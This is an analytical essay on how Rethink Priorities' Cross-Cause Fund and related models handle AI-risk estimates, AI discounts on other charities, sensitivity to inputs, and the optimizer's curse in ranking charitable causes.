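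Under the upside-skeptical profile, a higher estimate of AI risk makes the AI fund look worse. If a backfire raises the risk in proportion to its original level, as it did in the 2023 model, doubling the risk estimate doubles both the benefit and the harm, so a negative score becomes twice as negative. Changing the risk estimate therefore can't make the fund's score positive. Whether the score is positive depends on the ratio of benefit to harm and on how much the donor trusts the most optimistic outcomes.

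The model also leaves out the damage that one bad project can do to related ones. Rethink Priorities notes that this is a particular risk in policy work and thinks it may matter most for AI, where several grantmakers are trying to influence policy in the same countries. Including this damage would shrink an already very small margin.

### The 40% discount

In the launch announcement, Rethink Priorities defined the AI discount as the weight that a worldview gives to a near-term AI catastrophe. A weight of 10% cuts that worldview's score for every fund outside AI safety by 10%. Marcus Davis gave Leong a broader definition, saying that the cut could stand for an existential catastrophe or for AI reducing or eliminating the effect of other charities' work. He thought the default of 40% was large enough to cover all these possibilities.

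Leong asked how the team had arrived at 40%. Davis said he had informally asked several people who work on cause prioritisation or AI, including some at AI labs, what discount seemed appropriate. He then chose the number based on their answers and his own judgement. He described it as an approximation with no rigorous model behind it, and hoped to improve it with formal surveys or something like a Delphi panel, in which experts give estimates, see one another's answers and revise their own.

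Davis was open about this, and an informal poll is better than nothing. But the 40% discount is far above most published probabilities of an AI catastrophe. The median expert in the 2022 forecasting tournament gave 5% by 2050. With a 5% chance of catastrophe, a 40% discount implies that AI would also wipe out 37% of the value of other charities in the worlds where no catastrophe happens. So most of the discount is a guess about how far AI will make other work unnecessary, which the tournament didn't cover. Hazem worked through the same question for donations to GiveWell's charities and arrived at a 26% discount. A donor who followed the announcement's definition and entered a probability of catastrophe would get a much lower figure than the default.

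The single discount also doesn't account for when AI would have its effect. Suppose there is a 40% chance that AI kills everyone ten years from now. A hen campaign whose benefits all arrive within ten years would lose none of them. A child saved from malaria today with 60 years left to live would lose a third of those years on average. The blanket discount would reduce the benefits of both by 40%.

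Davis had a weak intuition that the exact percentage mattered less than considering when the effects happen in each field and distinguishing work that achieves less from work that is less likely to achieve anything. A certain 40% loss and a 40% chance of total loss are the same for a donor who maximises expected value. For a donor with the moderate difference-making risk aversion in Duffy's reports (a power of 1.54), the certain loss leaves 60% of the value and the gamble leaves about 46%.

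### Which funds deserve a discount

Leong doubted that animal charities would adapt. Davis had pointed out that the animal funds know about AI and seem likely to use it, and that giving to a fund doesn't permanently commit anyone to its current projects. AI might make animal work more effective, for instance by making farm conditions much cheaper to monitor. Leong agreed that competent organisations are more likely to adapt, but suspected that "a huge amount of stickiness" would get in the way. He thought people who work on biosecurity could move to new problems more easily than people who work on animals.

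A blanket discount treats the two groups the same. Davis said the team included biosecurity because AI could also make today's biosecurity work irrelevant, but he conceded that Leong might be right about the staff. He gave two further reasons for a smaller discount. Some AI disasters could involve engineered pathogens, so biosecurity is partly AI safety work. And some protective measures, such as making protective equipment more widely available, would still be useful in a world with advanced AI. He could imagine separate discounts for biosecurity and nuclear weapons in a later version.

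The discount may also count AI risk twice for these two funds. Duffy said that the value of the future in the model depends partly on the probability that humanity survives. If that probability already includes the danger from AI, that danger lowers the biosecurity fund's score once, and the discount lowers it again. The AI fund gets no matching discount for the chance that a pandemic or nuclear war makes AI safety moot.

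### Testing Davis's 90%

Davis told Leong that raising the discount to 90% doesn't send much more money to AI or substantially change the animal share, and that it lowers the total for catastrophic risks. He attributed this to interactions between risk preferences, diminishing returns, cost-effectiveness and the way the model combines worldviews.

The table shows how far this holds, using the March 2026 scores under the neutral profile with a uniform discount on every fund except the AI fund. Rethink Priorities hasn't published these calculations, and the data behind the May split may differ.

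| Discount | Biosecurity | Nuclear weapons | AI | GiveWell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.12 × 10^31 | 1.11 × 10^31 | 1.10 × 10^30 | 20,024 |
| 40% | 6.72 × 10^30 | 6.66 × 10^30 | 1.10 × 10^30 | 12,014 |
| 90% | 1.12 × 10^30 | 1.11 × 10^30 | 1.10 × 10^30 | 2,002 |
| 95% | 5.60 × 10^29 | 5.55 × 10^29 | 1.10 × 10^30 | 1,001 |

With no discount, the AI fund gets nothing until donations have pushed the biosecurity and nuclear funds' returns down to about 10% of their starting level, which hadn't happened by the last step of the walkthrough's $100 million example. At a 40% discount, those returns only have to fall to about 16%. At 90%, the three funds are practically tied, and the AI fund takes the lead once the discount passes about 90.2%. At 95%, it scores about twice as high as the other two.

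So Davis's 90% is right at the edge of a large change in allocation, at least for this worldview. Even at 90%, the worldview would move a good part of its money to AI, perhaps a third if the three funds' returns fall at similar speeds. His statement can still be true of the whole fund if few of the 14 worldviews are like this one. If such worldviews held 20% of the credence and the budget were split by credence, moving a third of their money would give AI an extra 7% or so of the total budget. Leong would have learned more from a test at 95%.

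Davis said that making everything else less cost-effective doesn't change the fact that a donor needs a certain attitude to risk to back long shots. For a worldview with the upside-skeptical profile, he is right. The AI fund scores −2.71 × 10^31, and discounting the other funds can't raise that above zero. GiveWell stays ahead at any discount below 100%, and at exactly 100% nothing is worth funding. The Donor Compass quiz presents the discount as a question about how much priority AI risk should get over other causes, so a cautious donor who moves the slider up may be surprised to see no more money going to AI.

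The result is similar when the model maximises expected choiceworthiness, which averages the two worldviews' scores. The AI fund's average is positive only if the credence in the neutral view is above about 96%, while the threshold for the biosecurity fund is about 4.4%.

| Credence in the neutral profile | AI fund's average score | Discount needed for AI to lead |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.10 × 10^30 | 90.2% |
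| 99% | 8.2 × 10^29 | 92.6% |
| 97% | 2.5 × 10^29 | 97.7% |
| 96% | −2.8 × 10^28 | None |
| 80% | −4.5 × 10^30 | None |

Under this method, a donor who is 80% confident in plain expected value would therefore give everything to biosecurity and nothing to AI safety. This is strange, because many people expect AI to dominate the tool's results. Rethink Priorities seems to expect this too. To explain why AI doesn't get 100% of the fund, it says that pure expected value might suggest going all in on AI, but that a little risk aversion or doubt about the far future favours a more diversified portfolio. But pure expected value gave AI nothing in Rethink Priorities' own walkthrough.

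The fall in the total for catastrophic risks is the hardest part of Davis's answer to explain. He thought it probably happened because the discount also applies to biosecurity and nuclear weapons. But the discount applies equally to hens and nets, so within a single worldview only AI moves up and the other funds keep their order. Any money that biosecurity loses goes to AI, so the total for catastrophic risks stays the same or rises. If the total really falls, the cause has to be the way the worldviews affect one another. For example, two worldviews that had agreed on biosecurity might no longer reach a deal once one prefers AI and the other thinks AI grants do harm. Or one worldview's money might use up the AI fund's best projects, and a second worldview that had been funding AI might then switch to hens.

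### The far future and the worldviews that ignore it

The value of the long-run future enters the scores of all three catastrophic-risk funds in the same way. Making the future a thousand times larger would multiply each score by about a thousand, including the AI fund's negative score, and leave their order unchanged. The size of the future does affect how these funds compare with nets and hens, but the time-of-perils assumption already makes the numbers so large that the exact size hardly matters.

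Duffy said the variety of worldviews in the model addresses this problem. Because some of the 14 worldviews give the far future no weight, she said, the model can count effects after 500 years without letting them dominate the calculation, so inputs such as moral weights can still influence the result. She recommended that people sceptical of distant effects use the advanced mode to set the weights for 100 to 500 years and for 500 years onwards to zero.

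The five "clueless" worldviews, which hold 30% of the credence, already count only what AI safety achieves within a century, so the 10^30s disappear and the AI discount becomes much more important. With the walkthrough's discount factors for the first 100 years and zero after that, preventing an extinction that would otherwise happen immediately saves about 590 billion discounted life-years. Assuming the scores are per $1 million, as in the Data Viewer, a project would have to reduce extinction risk by about 0.34 basis points per $1 billion to match GiveWell.

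| AI discount | Net risk reduction needed to match GiveWell, per $1 billion |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.34 basis points |
| 40% | 0.20 basis points |
| 90% | 0.03 basis points |

All but the last of these fall within the 0.1 to 10 basis points that Clatterbuck reports as typical among researchers. But if benefits exceed harm by only 4%, as in the March data, an AI fund whose successes remove an average of one basis point per $1 billion would achieve a net reduction of at most 0.04 basis points per $1 billion. It would lose to nets at a 40% discount and narrowly beat them at 90%, so for a risk-neutral donor with a worldview like this, the discount determines whether AI gets any money. Hens would be harder to beat in any of these worldviews that gives them a high moral weight.

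Duffy also suggested a better way to handle the far future, a Bayesian discount that David Bernard described in the CURVE sequence. It shrinks an estimate more the less reliable the estimate is. Applied year by year, it would shrink effects in the millionth year more than effects in the 501st, which a single weight for the whole period after 500 years can't do. Duffy admitted that the team has no good intuition for how large the discount on that period should be, since uncertainty could grow very fast. The November version of the model still applies the same factors to everything after 500 years.

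### A multiplier for each fund

By November 2026, Rethink Priorities had replaced the discount with a separate multiplier for each fund, representing AI's effect on that fund's expected cost-effectiveness. A multiplier of 0.6 is equivalent to the old 40% discount. It can also be above 1, for instance if AI speeds up the research that a fund pays for. The multiplier no longer includes the chance that extinction cuts a fund's effects short, because the team models that separately.

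This fixes several of the problems that Leong and Davis discussed. Biosecurity can now have a higher multiplier than hen campaigns, and a user who expects AI to make farm monitoring cheaper can say so. Because extinction is separate from the other effects of AI, users should no longer have to combine both in one percentage, as Davis did with his 40%. The separation could also prevent double counting of AI risk if the team uses one estimate of that risk throughout.

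The multipliers can also change rankings that the blanket discount couldn't. GiveWell's neutral score in the March data is about 7% higher than the lead exposure fund's, but with multipliers of 0.60 for GiveWell and 0.65 for lead, the lead fund would rank higher. Nobody knows the effect of AI on either field to within five percentage points, so under a worldview that counts only people in the near future, the first dollar could switch between the two on very little evidence. Allocations under far-future worldviews would barely change, because their scores for the catastrophic-risk funds are 10^26 times as high.

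Each fund still has one number for all time periods. A multiplier on expected cost-effectiveness also doesn't distinguish a smaller effect from a smaller chance of any effect, except where the cause is extinction. And according to Rethink Priorities' FAQ, the effect of AI on each fund is now a fixed input that doesn't depend on the worldview, whereas in May each worldview could have its own AI discount. In November, a worldview in which AI transforms everything in five years and one in which little happens share the same multipliers when the fund sets its split. Donors can still enter their own numbers, but disagreement about AI no longer leads the fund to spread its money, as disagreement about hens does.

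The AI multipliers, extinction shares and tractability figures are all best guesses, so the most useful thing Rethink Priorities could publish is a table of how the fund's allocation changes as each one varies. The team promised a sensitivity analysis at launch but hadn't published it by 18 November, when it was asking readers to check back soon.

Rethink Priorities reports from internal analysis that beliefs about animal weights, risk and cluelessness matter at least as much as cost-effectiveness, but it gives no figures. AI isn't on that list, which fits Davis's claim that the discount does little. His remark about 90% is the closest thing to a published test of the AI assumptions, and it covers only one alternative value for one input.

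## Which inputs change the rankings across these models

Davis's 90% test changed one AI input in one model. In the other models, the effect of a different AI risk estimate would depend mostly on where each modeller used it in the calculation.

| Model | Where the AI risk enters | Where its value came from | Does AI safety's value rise in proportion? | What reverses the order of causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
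| Microdooms per worker | An assumed total cut of 10 or 20 percentage points | The author's assumption | Yes, if the share of risk removed stays the same | Low risk and low tractability together |
| Hazem's calculator | A direct multiplier | A misattributed forecast | Yes | Low tractability, counting only people alive today |
| Ord's constant-risk model | Total extinction risk per century | Illustrative | No, it cancels out | Whether the danger ever ends |
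| Muñoz Morán's scenarios | Yearly extinction risk from all causes | Illustrative | Only if the danger passes soon | Later risk and growth in value |
| Duffy's few generations | Hidden in basis points per $1 billion | Opinions of existential risk researchers | Only if the user raises the basis points to match | Hen welfare ranges, risk aversion |
| Cross-cause model, 2023 | A yearly rate for each era | The team's best guesses | Nearly, over a thousand years | Time horizon, risk aversion |
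| Moral Parliament Tool | Hidden in a project's scale or chance of success | Scales chosen to give intuitive rankings | Within a worldview, but not in the final budget | Aggregation method |
| Portfolio Builder | Hidden in the payoff | An example of 3 basis points per $1 billion | Yes, under expected value | Risk aversion, diminishing returns |
| Cross-Cause Fund | AI's share of extinction risk, and a discount on other funds | Expert consultation and Davis's informal poll | Yes for the AI fund's score, even when it is negative | Risk profile, credences, aggregation method |

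Hazem is the only modeller here who took an AI risk input from a named forecast, and he used the wrong number. Modellers could take many inputs from the tournament and Carlsmith's six premises, but the models mostly use their makers' guesses.

### One test with the whole range of forecasts

Rethink Priorities describes a simple way to handle an uncertain input by trying its highest and lowest plausible values. If the decision stays the same, the uncertainty doesn't matter.

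The test below uses an invented project that spends $1 billion and removes a thousandth of the AI risk. The risk estimates are Fodor's 0.0005%, the tournament superforecasters' 0.38%, Carlsmith's original 5%, and 77% from one of Carlsmith's reviewers. These forecasts cover different events and dates, but the test treats them all as the chance of extinction in one century. Each result is the project's benefit as a multiple of the benefit from spending $1 billion on bed nets, which saves 200,000 lives or 12 million life-years.

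| AI risk | One-off danger, only people alive today count | Same AI risk every century, no other risks | Same AI risk every century, plus 5% from other causes | Risk only discounts the nets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005% | 0.0002 | 67 | 0.007 | 2.0 |
| 0.38% | 0.15 | 67 | 4.7 | 2.0 |
| 5% | 2 | 67 | 33 | 2.1 |
| 77% | 31 | 67 | 63 | 8.7 |

If the danger occurs only once, the result is proportional to the risk and varies 154,000-fold. The project beats nets when the risk is above 2.5%, so a donor who trusts the tournament's experts (3%) would choose AI safety, and one who trusts its superforecasters would choose nets.

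If the same AI risk returns every century and nothing else threatens humanity, the size of the risk cancels out and the project is always 67 times as good as nets. That is hard to believe at a risk of 0.0005%, and it holds only because a civilisation with no other dangers would last 20 million years on average. Adding a 5% risk from other causes removes most of that future, and the project then does far worse than nets at the lowest AI risk estimate.

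The last column models a donor who followed Rethink Priorities' launch announcement and entered the probability of an AI catastrophe as the discount on other funds. It assumes that the project is twice as good as nets before any discount. Across the full range of forecasts, the result then changes only about fourfold, and nearly all of that change comes from probabilities above 5%. Even a 77% discount is below the 90.2% at which the AI fund ranks first in the March 2026 data.

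### How far the other inputs range

| Input | Low | High | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI risk, all forecasts | 0.0005% | 77% | 154,000-fold |
| AI risk, the two groups in *Roots of Disagreement* | 0.12% | 20% | 170-fold |
| Basis points removed per $1 billion | 0.003 | 10 | 3,000-fold |
| Benefit left after subtracting backfires | 4% | 87% | 22-fold |
| Life-years at stake | 320 billion | 10^39 | 3 × 10^27-fold |
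| Hen's welfare range | 0.002 | 0.869 | 430-fold |
| Shrimp's welfare range | 0.000001 | 0.031 | 30,000-fold |
| Aggregation method (biosecurity's share in the fund's $10 million example) | 20% | 100% | 5-fold |

The spreads don't all measure the same thing. The third row already includes the AI risk, so multiplying it by the first two would double-count that risk. There are too few published figures for tractability alone to give a range. The 10^39 life-years figure is the size of the future that the Cross-Cause Fund's scores imply if a fund removes one basis point of risk per $1 billion. The backfire row compares the March 2026 AI fund, where at most 4% of the benefit remains after subtracting harm, with the default AI megaproject in the 2023 model.

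The time horizon has by far the largest spread. Once a donor gives the far future any real weight, nets rank below the catastrophic-risk funds, and changing the AI risk estimate only moves money among those funds. The forecasts matter most to a donor who counts only the next century or so. For that donor, the difference in AI risk estimates between the two groups in *Roots of Disagreement* is enough to put AI safety either well above or well below nets.

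The chance of backfire varies only a little, but it can turn a score negative, as the AI fund's thin margin in the March data shows. Risk aversion can also do this, but the level of AI risk can't. So a donor who thinks AI is extremely dangerous may still have no reason to fund AI safety work if that work is about as likely to raise the danger as to lower it.

Cage-free campaigns can rank above or below both bed nets and AI safety, depending on the weight given to animals. In Duffy's model, cage-free campaigns do 59 times as much good as nets when a hen's welfare range averages 0.29, so the two would tie at a range of about 0.005. That is near the bottom of the Moral Weight Project's distribution for chickens, though well above what neuron counts would give.

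The exact weight matters a great deal near that threshold but hardly at all far above it. Rethink Priorities shows this with an example that splits $100 million by credence. Worldviews that value animals, with a weight of 0.4 for chickens and 0.1 for shrimp, get 40% of the credence, so animal funds get $40 million. Halving those weights would probably leave animal funds as the best option for these worldviews, so the funds would still get $40 million. Raising the credence in these worldviews by 10 percentage points would move another $10 million to animal funds.

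Credences and risk attitudes are even harder to settle with evidence than AI risk. In a post for the CURVE sequence, Marcus Davis and Peter Wildeford, who co-led Rethink Priorities, reviewed the main alternatives to expected value and found that each gives up a principle that sounds reasonable. For example, a donor who rounds tiny probabilities down to zero might ignore a chance of 1 in 100 billion but let a slightly larger one determine the whole decision. Davis and Wildeford thought a donor would need to be perhaps more than 90% sure of one theory before doubts about the others stopped mattering. They also found that small changes in risk aversion, or in the assumed path of future risk, could change what a donor should fund.

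### When risk and tractability move together

So far the test has changed one input at a time, but evidence about one input is often evidence about another. A report that convinces a donor that alignment is very hard should raise their estimate of AI risk but lower their estimate of how much of that risk money can remove.

Suppose a donor thinks alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard.

| | Alignment is easy | Alignment is hard | Average |
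|---|---|---|---|
| AI risk | 2% | 18% | 10% |
| Share of the risk that $1 billion removes | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.055% |
| Risk removed by $1 billion | 0.2 basis points | 0.18 basis points | 0.19 basis points |

A model that multiplies the two averages gets 10% × 0.055%, or 0.55 basis points, which is more than twice the 0.25 needed to match nets if only people alive today count. The correct answer is 0.19, which is too low to match nets. Ignoring the correlation therefore overstates the project's value almost threefold and reverses the ranking.

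If the report raises the donor's credence in the hard scenario from 50% to 90%, the average risk rises to 16.4%. If the donor updates only the AI risk input, the project's estimated value rises from 0.55 to 0.90 basis points, but the correct value falls from 0.19 to 0.18. A donor who becomes much more worried about AI may therefore have no more reason to fund safety research than before.

High risk can also go with high tractability. If the risk is high because developers are careless, cheap precautions might remove a lot of it. Swapping the two tractability figures in the table gives 0.91 basis points, almost five times the original answer. Someone whose high estimate comes from Carlsmith's premise 3 (alignment is much harder) should probably fund different work from someone whose high estimate comes from premise 4 (some deployed systems do great damage). A modeller can include either kind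 of correlation by drawing a scenario at random and then using that scenario's risk and tractability. The 2023 cross-cause model drew its inputs independently.

A high risk of AI catastrophe also lowers the value of other work by cutting off its later benefits, and nets lose more than hen campaigns because their benefits take longer to arrive. If the catastrophe would come in ten years, as in the earlier example, nets lose 15% of their value at an 18% risk and less than 2% at a 2% risk. In the two-scenario example, these losses raise the AI project from about 76% as good as nets to about 83%, which isn't enough to change the order. At a 77% risk, nets would lose 64% of their value, and the value of hen campaigns relative to nets would almost triple, even with no new evidence about hens.

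Other dangers also affect the value of AI safety work. Rethink Priorities points out that alignment work is worth much less if a nuclear war is coming soon, and much more if well-aligned AI would make nuclear war less likely.

### Karnofsky's case against literal estimates

Ranking causes with these models assumes that a donor should act on their estimates. In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), Karnofsky warned against taking rough estimates literally, even when they are as likely to be too low as too high. If someone can save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit, but guesses wildly that $1,000 of medical research would save two lives, a ranking by expected value favours the research. Ranking this way also gives charities a reason to hide details that might lower a high estimate.

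Karnofsky gives the example of choosing between a restaurant with three reviews averaging five stars and one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the second average more. The beer-rating site BeerAdvocate adjusted for small numbers of reviews by adding ten imaginary reviews at the site's average of 3.66. With the same formula, the first restaurant would score 3.97 and the second 4.70.

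For charities, Karnofsky replaces the imaginary reviews with a prior. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, worked out the formula for him, assuming that both the prior and the error in the estimate follow bell curves:

**adjusted estimate = (prior ÷ σₚ² + estimate ÷ σₑ²) ÷ (1 ÷ σₚ² + 1 ÷ σₑ²)**

Here *σₚ* is the spread of the prior and *σₑ* the spread of the error. Suppose the prior is 0 with a spread of 1, and someone claims that an action is worth *X* but could easily be wrong by *X*. The adjusted estimate is *X* ÷ (*X*² + 1). A claim of 1 becomes 0.5, a claim of 10 becomes about 0.1, and a claim of 100 becomes about 0.01. Extravagant claims with no support therefore count for less as they get larger. Karnofsky offered this as a reply to Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger demands money by threatening an unimaginably large harm.

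The result depends on the shape of the curves, though. Many cost-effectiveness estimates are products of several uncertain numbers, so a logarithmic scale fits them better. On that scale, a larger claim still gives a larger adjusted estimate if its reliability stays the same. The AI fund's neutral score in the March data is about 5 × 10^25 times GiveWell's. If the donor uses the prior from the earlier example about nets and the AI estimate is accurate to within a factor of 100, the donor's best guess is still that the AI fund is about 140,000 times as good. If the AI estimate could be wrong by a factor of 10^10, the best guess is that the fund is about twice as good. Nobody has measured that error, so the ranking depends on the donor's guess about it.

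The choice of prior is also a judgement. BeerAdvocate gave no reason for choosing ten imaginary reviews, and Karnofsky believed that the rankings had changed dramatically when the site lowered the number. With charities, it isn't clear whether the average should cover health charities, all charities or everything people do to help others.

### Many weak arguments or one long one

Karnofsky later gave a broader version of the objection in GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014). In sequence thinking, a person makes a best guess at each step of one model and accepts the result. In cluster thinking, the person considers the decision from several angles, such as a calculation, expert opinion and the track record of similar projects, and limits the influence of any angle that is very uncertain. Under cluster thinking, a shaky argument that animal welfare is 100,000 times as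 promising as global poverty counts for no more than a shaky argument that it is ten times as promising.

His example compares a charity that vaccinates children with one whose research might make space colonisation more likely. A sequence thinker halves the estimate for vaccines twice, and cuts the estimate for space research by 95%, 75%, 80% and 95% for uncertainty, weaker management, expert opinion and track record. Together, these adjustments lower space research by a factor of 2,000 compared with vaccines. If the original calculation made space research a million times as good, it still comes out 500 times as good.

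The 2023 model and the Cross-Cause Fund give numbers much larger than a million, so ad hoc cuts of this size wouldn't change their rankings either. Karnofsky mainly worries that one missing or badly estimated step can ruin a long calculation, and that such mistakes usually make unusual projects look too good. He also points out that successful forecasters tend to combine several models without letting any one dominate.

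Splitting the budget by credence partly answers him, since each worldview determines only its own share of the spending. But all 14 worldviews use the same estimates of what each fund achieves, so a mistake in those estimates affects every worldview that gives them weight. Combining separate estimates of the AI fund from people who model it differently would be closer to cluster thinking.

Karnofsky accepts that cluster thinking is harder to explain and can look strange, for instance when it gives equal weight to a claim that one charity's goal is 200 billion times as important and a claim that the other charity is better run. He thinks sequence thinking is better for discussion and for finding new ideas because it makes assumptions visible, and he suspects the world has too little of it, but he objects to letting it make the final decision.

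### The optimizer's curse

Even a donor who accepts expected value reasoning should expect the top option in a ranking to turn out worse than its estimate. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, showed that this happens even if every estimate is unbiased, because the option ranked first is more likely than the others to have been overestimated. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Optimizer's curse* quotes their simplest case, in which three options are all worth zero and the estimate of each has an error with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the highest of the three estimates is 0.85.

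The optimizer's curse is worse when some estimates are more uncertain than others. *The best cause will disappoint you*, a blog post by titotal, simulates a charity evaluator that ranks 30 projects. The projects' true values all come from the same distribution, with an average of zero and a spread of 100 lives. The evaluator's errors have a spread of 50 lives for 15 well-studied projects and 200 for 15 speculative ones. In 10,000 runs, a speculative project came first 93% of the time, and it was usually the wrong choice. Funding the top-ranked well-studied project saved nearly twice as many lives as funding the top-ranked project overall.

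Smith and Winkler's remedy is to shrink each estimate towards a prior. The estimate gets this weight:

**weight = 1 ÷ (1 + (spread of errors ÷ spread of true values)²)**

In titotal's simulation, the evaluator multiplies the scores of well-studied projects by 0.8 and those of speculative projects by 0.2, so a speculative project has to score four times as high to rank equally. With this correction, the evaluator picked a well-studied project 90% of the time and chose correctly 75% of the time.

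If a donor applied these weights to Duffy's scenarios and to nets, scenario 4 would fall from about ten times as good as nets to about 2.5 times, and scenario 3 from 4.6 times to roughly equal. However, the weights come from an invented example. The right weights depend on how large the errors are compared with the real differences between projects. If AI safety projects vary four times as much in true value as health projects, and the errors are also four times as large, both should get the same weight. AI projects plausibly vary more, since a few might matter enormously, but nobody has data on either spread. Long-tailed errors would make the curse worse, while errors shared by several projects would make it milder.

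GiveWell doesn't correct specifically for the optimizer's curse, but it makes some related adjustments, such as multiplying the results of an influential deworming study by 0.13. According to titotal, GiveWell thinks its scrutiny of each programme reduces the problem. GiveWell's *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* discusses a proposal by Noah Haber to replace the average with a cautious estimate, such as the 20th percentile of a simulation. Under that rule, the AI megaproject in the 2023 model would be valued at zero, because it has no effect in 97.3% of samples. So would almost any other project that rarely succeeds, including most efforts to reduce extinction risk.

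titotal found no discussion of the curse in Rethink Priorities' work on the 2023 model and thought the model needed one. The Cross-Cause Fund's upside-skeptical profile is a partial substitute, but it treats every fund the same way and takes no account of how well researchers have tested the inputs.

### Precision, and the alternative of no model

Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) argues that donors can't avoid the curse by relying on judgement instead of models, because someone who compares charities informally is still uncertain, may still be biased and still picks the option that looks best. titotal expects gut feelings to make the problem worse, since they add another source of error.

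In defence of their models, Davis and Wildeford said that they don't take the results literally, but that vague qualitative judgements usually make the same difficulties worse. Rethink Priorities points out that someone might call both a project with a 1% chance of success and one with a 0.001% chance "unlikely", although the first is a thousand times as likely to succeed. It also argues that people can easily bend informal reasoning towards the answer they want, while an explicit model forces them to follow the numbers.

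Outsiders caught errors in Hazem's forecast, Duffy's malaria figure and the 2023 model's cost of cash transfers, which they could not have done if the donors had relied on intuition. This supports the claim that others can check these models.

Explicit models may not be hard to manipulate, given how the team chose the scales in the Moral Parliament Tool. Modellers can adjust the inputs until they like the answer and publish only the final version. Explicit models can also spread mistakes. If a thousand donors each guess how much AI will undermine other charities, some of their errors will cancel out, but if they all accept a default of 40%, they will all share any error in it.

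Rethink Priorities acknowledges that its recommended split can look more certain than it is. It says many nearby splits are probably just as defensible, and that it publishes one because a fund has to decide where each dollar goes. The uncertainty is wider than "nearby" suggests, since changing the aggregation method in its own example raises biosecurity's share of the budget from 20% to 100%.

Rethink Priorities also defends the cost of modelling by saying that when donors allocate hundreds of millions of dollars, even a 0.001% improvement could justify spending $1 million on models. This arithmetic is wrong. On a budget of $200 million, a 0.001% improvement is worth $2,000, and it would take a 0.5% improvement to pay for $1 million of research. That is still easy to achieve if causes differ by orders of magnitude, and a model could do it just by moving money away from a fund that does harm.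 But the model has to identify that fund correctly, and critics can't easily check this for the AI fund while the methodology page leaves out the fund's main inputs.
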